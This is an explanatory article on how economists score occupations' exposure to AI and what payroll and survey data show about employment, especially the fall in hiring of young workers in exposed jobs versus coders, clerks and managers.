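exposure = sum of (weight × task score) / sum of weights.

Core tasks have a weight of 2 and supplemental tasks a weight of 1. The table applies these weights to the furniture shop's head of customer service, using invented tasks and ratings.

| Task | Weight | Task score | Share of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering written complaints | 2 | 1 | 20% |
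| Compiling call figures from the phone system | 2 | 0.5 | 15% |
| Negotiating budgets and staffing with other departments | 2 | 0 | 35% |
| Coaching the phone staff | 2 | 0 | 20% |
| Writing notices about the rota | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| Inspecting damaged returns | 1 | 0 | 5% |

The weighted scores add up to 4 and the weights to 10, so the exposure is 0.40. Eloundou and colleagues also calculate a lower bound, which ignores tasks that need extra software, and an upper bound, which counts them in full. Here the bounds would be 0.30 and 0.50.

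The two tasks that score 1 take up a quarter of the week, so halving the time they take would save five hours out of 40. A score of 0.40 therefore doesn't mean that AI could do 40% of the job.

### From possible use to actual use

In March 2026, two economists at Anthropic published a measure called observed exposure, which also takes account of what people use AI for (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026, *Labor market impacts of AI*). A task counts only if a language model could in theory speed it up and Anthropic's records include enough work-related use of Claude for it. Automated use gets full weight, and use in which a person works with Claude gets half. Massenkoff and McCrory then average the task scores, weighting each by the time workers spend on the task.

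Suppose firms have automated replies to complaints, people compile call figures with Claude's help, and hardly anyone uses Claude for rota notices. The head's observed exposure is then 20% + 0.5 × 15%, or 27.5%. Negotiating with other departments, the largest part of the week, adds nothing to either score.

Computing and office administration score almost the same on the theoretical measure, at 94% and 90%. Actual use is much lower. Anthropic reports that Claude covered 33% of the tasks in computing occupations as a group and 75% of those done by computer programmers, the highest share of any occupation.

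The 75% score covers only computer programmers, whom official statistics count separately from software developers. Developers outnumbered programmers by almost five to one in 2022, according to *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), so most people who write software for a living belong to an occupation with a different score.

### Clerks and coordinators

Observed exposure is about as high in office administration as in computing. *How AI will reshape work* (Yanatma, 2026) gives 34.3% for office and administrative jobs and 35.8% for computing, slightly more than the 33% in Anthropic's text. This seems to contradict the idea that AI has gone further in coding than in office work.

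The apparent contradiction comes from the kind of office work in that group, which includes customer service representatives, at 70%, and data entry keyers, at 67%. A data entry keyer copies information from a document into a database. A computer can often check the result, and the keyer doesn't need other departments to agree to it. This clerical work has more in common with coding than with office work that depends on coordination.

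People whose main job is coordination mostly belong to other occupational groups, such as management, which scores 91.3% on the theoretical measure. Management isn't among the seven groups Yanatma lists as having relatively high observed exposure. The lowest of those is education, at 18.2%, so management's observed exposure is probably lower than that.

Project managers don't have their own group in official statistics, which include IT project managers under computing and most others under business and finance, where observed exposure averages 28.4%. That average also covers accountants and financial analysts, so it is a poor guide to how much of a project manager's work people do with AI.

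The contrast is clearer between skills than between job titles. Anthropic analyzed the skills that appeared in people's conversations with Claude and found that reading, writing and critical thinking were common, while managerial skills such as negotiation were rare. Labeling may explain some of this difference, because a manager who asks for help with a difficult email while preparing to negotiate may be counted as writing.

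### Weaknesses of the scores

Observed exposure covers only users of Anthropic's models, who are unusual. Crane and Soto note that computing tasks made up more than a third of the Claude conversations in Anthropic's first data release, although computing jobs are only 3.4% of US employment. A study of ChatGPT's consumer plans found that 4.2% of prompts concerned programming. An assistant inside an email program, like the one in the Microsoft trial, could do a lot of office work without affecting Anthropic's figures.

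The task lists can also misrepresent a job. O*NET's list for software developers emphasizes designing software and meeting clients, so developers appear to do only a little coding. Crane and Soto found this so far from what developers report that they ignored the resulting score and classified developers as coders.

Coordination tasks are hard to rate for a different reason. Eloundou and colleagues write that people and GPT-4 tended to get "stuck" on tasks such as meetings and negotiations, where a model could help in theory but several people would have to change their habits. In the example, a rater who thought extra software could halve the time spent negotiating would give that task 0.5 instead of 0, and this one debatable rating would raise the head's exposure from 0.40 to 0.50. People and GPT-4 gave the same rating only about 66% of the time.

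Exposure scores also depend on how tasks are weighted. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) keeps the half-the-time rule but weights each task by its share of working time. This would lower the head's exposure from 0.40 to about 0.33, because negotiating takes up more than a third of the week.

All these scores treat a job as a list of separate tasks, but one task can depend on another. The head, for example, learns from the complaints which problems to raise at the budget meeting. If an agent answers all the complaints, the head may negotiate less well or have to spend time reading the agent's replies. Eloundou and colleagues concede that if jobs don't divide into separate tasks, their analysis "would largely be invalidated".

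Which jobs count as most exposed also depends on the score. Crane and Soto compared the most exposed fifth of workers by Eloundou's score with the most exposed fifth by Anthropic's early usage data. Only about half of the workers in one group were also in the other. Each group included more than 98% of coders, so the scores are more dependable for coding than for most office jobs.

A score based on training might separate clerical work from coordination better. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates occupations by how feasibly a model could be taught their tasks through reinforcement learning, and identifies jobs that score high on Eloundou's measure but low on this one. If automatic checks matter as much as the evidence on coding suggests, data entry should score high on both measures, unlike budget negotiations.

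### Unemployment hasn't risen more in exposed jobs

Massenkoff and McCrory used a monthly US household survey to compare the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% whose occupations had no observed exposure. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, unemployment had risen slightly more in the exposed group, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Their method could detect a difference of about one percentage point, so they might have missed a smaller effect.

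Peter McCrory repeated the comparison with newer data in July and still found no relative rise, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, used a different exposure score and found that since 2022 unemployment had risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed.

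Unemployment is a poor measure of what happens to people looking for their first job. The survey classifies unemployed people by their previous occupation, so a graduate who has never worked as a programmer doesn't count as an unemployed programmer, and one who stops looking and goes back to university doesn't count as unemployed at all.

Massenkoff and McCrory therefore also measured how often people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs. Young people entered highly exposed occupations at a 14% lower rate after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, while people over 25 saw no such fall. The result is barely statistically significant. Some who didn't enter these occupations may have stayed in their old jobs or found work elsewhere, and surveys often record job changes inaccurately.

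### The payroll study

Payroll records give more detail. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. The August version covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month from January 2021 to June 2026, all at the same set of firms.

They ranked occupations by Eloundou's score and divided them into fifths. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. In the other three fifths it grew by about 10%. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore at 0.89 of its starting level and in the others at 1.10, and

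0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81.

The study's main result is that young workers' employment in exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. The same calculation gave 15% with data up to July 2025, so the gap has widened. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so the figure doesn't mean that 19% of these workers lost their jobs.

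Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%. Employment at the firms rose by about 6% overall and by 4% in the most exposed fifth, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no evidence of widespread job losses.

The gap arose because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. Young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and this likelihood fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Base pay followed nearly the same trend in both groups of occupations, although the data exclude bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid jobs.

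The size of the gap may be specific to ADP's customers, which tend to be large firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 percentage points in the payroll data but only 2 in a large national survey, and the survey figure isn't statistically different from zero. In professional, information and financial services, the gap was 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey. Most of the difference between the two sources comes from education, health and public administration. The result is therefore more reliable for the kinds of firms that employ programmers and analysts than for the whole economy.

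Brynjolfsson and colleagues built rough indexes of two kinds of knowledge that bear directly on the difference between coding and coordination. People learn codified knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, and tacit knowledge from experience. The tacit index includes resolving conflicts and coaching others. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, while experienced workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge.

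The pattern for experienced workers remains when the researchers control for the share of people with degrees in each occupation, but the pattern for young workers doesn't. The tacit index also includes mechanical knowledge, so it measures much more than coordination. But the result fits the view that firms still need people who can settle disagreements between departments.

### Developers, managers and project managers

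Crane and Soto, economists at the US Federal Reserve, studied coders of all ages up to early 2026. They count developers, programmers and similar occupations as coders, who make up about 3.7% of US employment. The number of coders grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT's release and about 1% a year afterward. In industries where coders make up more than a tenth of the staff, growth stopped.

Part of the slowdown could have come from the industries coders work in. Suppose half of all coders work for software companies, which shrink by 2%, and half for banks, which grow by 4%. If each industry kept the same mix of staff, the number of coders would grow by 1%. If it falls by 2% instead, the three-point difference must come from something specific to coders. Crane and Soto did this calculation for the whole economy and found that annual growth in coder employment had slowed by about three percentage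 points for reasons specific to the occupation.

Those reasons may include AI, but the method can't identify them. Firms might have hired too many coders in particular during the pandemic. The number of coders in early 2026 was still fairly close to its projected 2016–2019 trend, which supports that explanation. The flat years after 2022 may partly offset unusually fast growth before them.

Cheaper software could also create jobs for developers. TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, argues that automation lowers prices and makes new products possible, which can raise demand enough to increase employment. If each developer becomes twice as productive, firms need more developers only when they want more than twice as much software. Crane and Soto expect this effect on demand to be stronger in the long run, when firms have had time to invent new products. For now, the number of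 coders is still growing, but more slowly.

TechInformed reports that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects some exposed occupations to shrink between 2024 and 2034, with 6% fewer computer programmers and 5% fewer customer service representatives. The programmer projection, like the 75% exposure score, excludes software developers, a much larger group.

The evidence on managers and project managers is indirect. Few managers are under 26, and in the payroll data employment grew among experienced workers even in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also list sales managers and financial managers among the remote-capable jobs with relatively low exposure, because they require human interaction. The number of project managers could still have fallen without showing up in data on the larger groups that include them. Crane and Soto's method could show whether firms employ fewer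 project managers relative to the rest of their staff.

### Why are firms hiring fewer young people?

ChatGPT appeared a few months after US interest rates began to rise and at about the time technology companies stopped expanding. AI, expensive borrowing and earlier overhiring would all reduce junior hiring from about 2022, so timing alone isn't enough to separate their effects. Examples from individual companies aren't enough either, whether they involve hiring a smaller share of juniors, as at Anthropic, or cutting existing staff, as at Cloudflare.

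The explanations predict different patterns across occupations. If interest rates were responsible, young workers should have fared worst in rate-sensitive occupations such as construction, which has little exposure to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and other explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in one respect but differed in AI exposure. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind employment in the least exposed fifth. The figures come from a set of firms with records since 2018, so they differ slightly from the main result.

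| What the comparison allows for | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0, not statistically significant |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, which also kept growing after rates stopped rising and began to fall. But the measure of sensitivity to rates relies on data from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may understate how much higher rates hurt software companies.

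Overhiring during the pandemic boom is a weak explanation for the whole gap, though it may still explain much of what happened to developers. If it explained the whole gap, the gap would be largest at technology companies and would have stopped growing once the boom had unwound, but neither happened. Leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the result, and leaving out technology firms reduces it only slightly. Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs had risen 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, and the other 17 took relative employment below its level in 2018 and 2019.

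Education is the hardest explanation to separate from AI. Controlling for degrees halves the gap. Employers may be less keen to hire graduates whose courses the pandemic disrupted, in which case the smaller gap is closer to AI's effect. Or AI may be replacing the textbook knowledge that graduates bring to their first jobs, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. But even among occupations with few graduates, the most exposed jobs shrank while the least exposed grew, which disrupted degree courses can't explain.

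Some of the decline began before ChatGPT, as *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) argues. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes producing a first version of something from judging whether it is right. White-collar occupations that consist mostly of producing first versions have grown more slowly in every period since 2012, and this trend did not shift after 2022. This suggests that firms were already moving away from such work, perhaps by using older software or sending the work abroad.

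A US Census Bureau study by Tucker found that early-career hiring in exposed industries fell immediately after ChatGPT appeared. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) notes that part of this trend may have begun earlier. An immediate fall is hard to attribute to AI, because ChatGPT could complete very little work alone in late 2022. Employers might have hired less because they expected better models, but the growing gap since 2025, when agents became useful, fits the timing of AI's development better.

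The best evidence that AI has reduced young workers' employment comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude from those where they mostly work with it. Young workers' employment fell in the first group. The second group showed no such decline, and employment there rose for workers over 40. Interest rates, remote work and pandemic schooling don't obviously explain this difference. But people may hand tasks over most often in routine jobs that were already shrinking, as Gan's results suggest.

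They also found that employment in the most exposed jobs fell furthest in the states that use Claude most, by about 19% among young workers. This is weaker evidence, because states with many Claude users probably also have many technology companies, which cut back for other reasons.

Comparing firms could distinguish these explanations more clearly. If interest rates or overhiring caused the decline, similar firms should have cut junior hiring at about the same time, whether or not they used AI. If AI caused it, each firm's cuts should come after it adopted AI and be deeper for junior programmers and clerks than for junior project coordinators. Chen and Stratton's study tracked firms this way and found no significant effect on employment, but its estimate for engineers was too imprecise to rule out a substantial fall.
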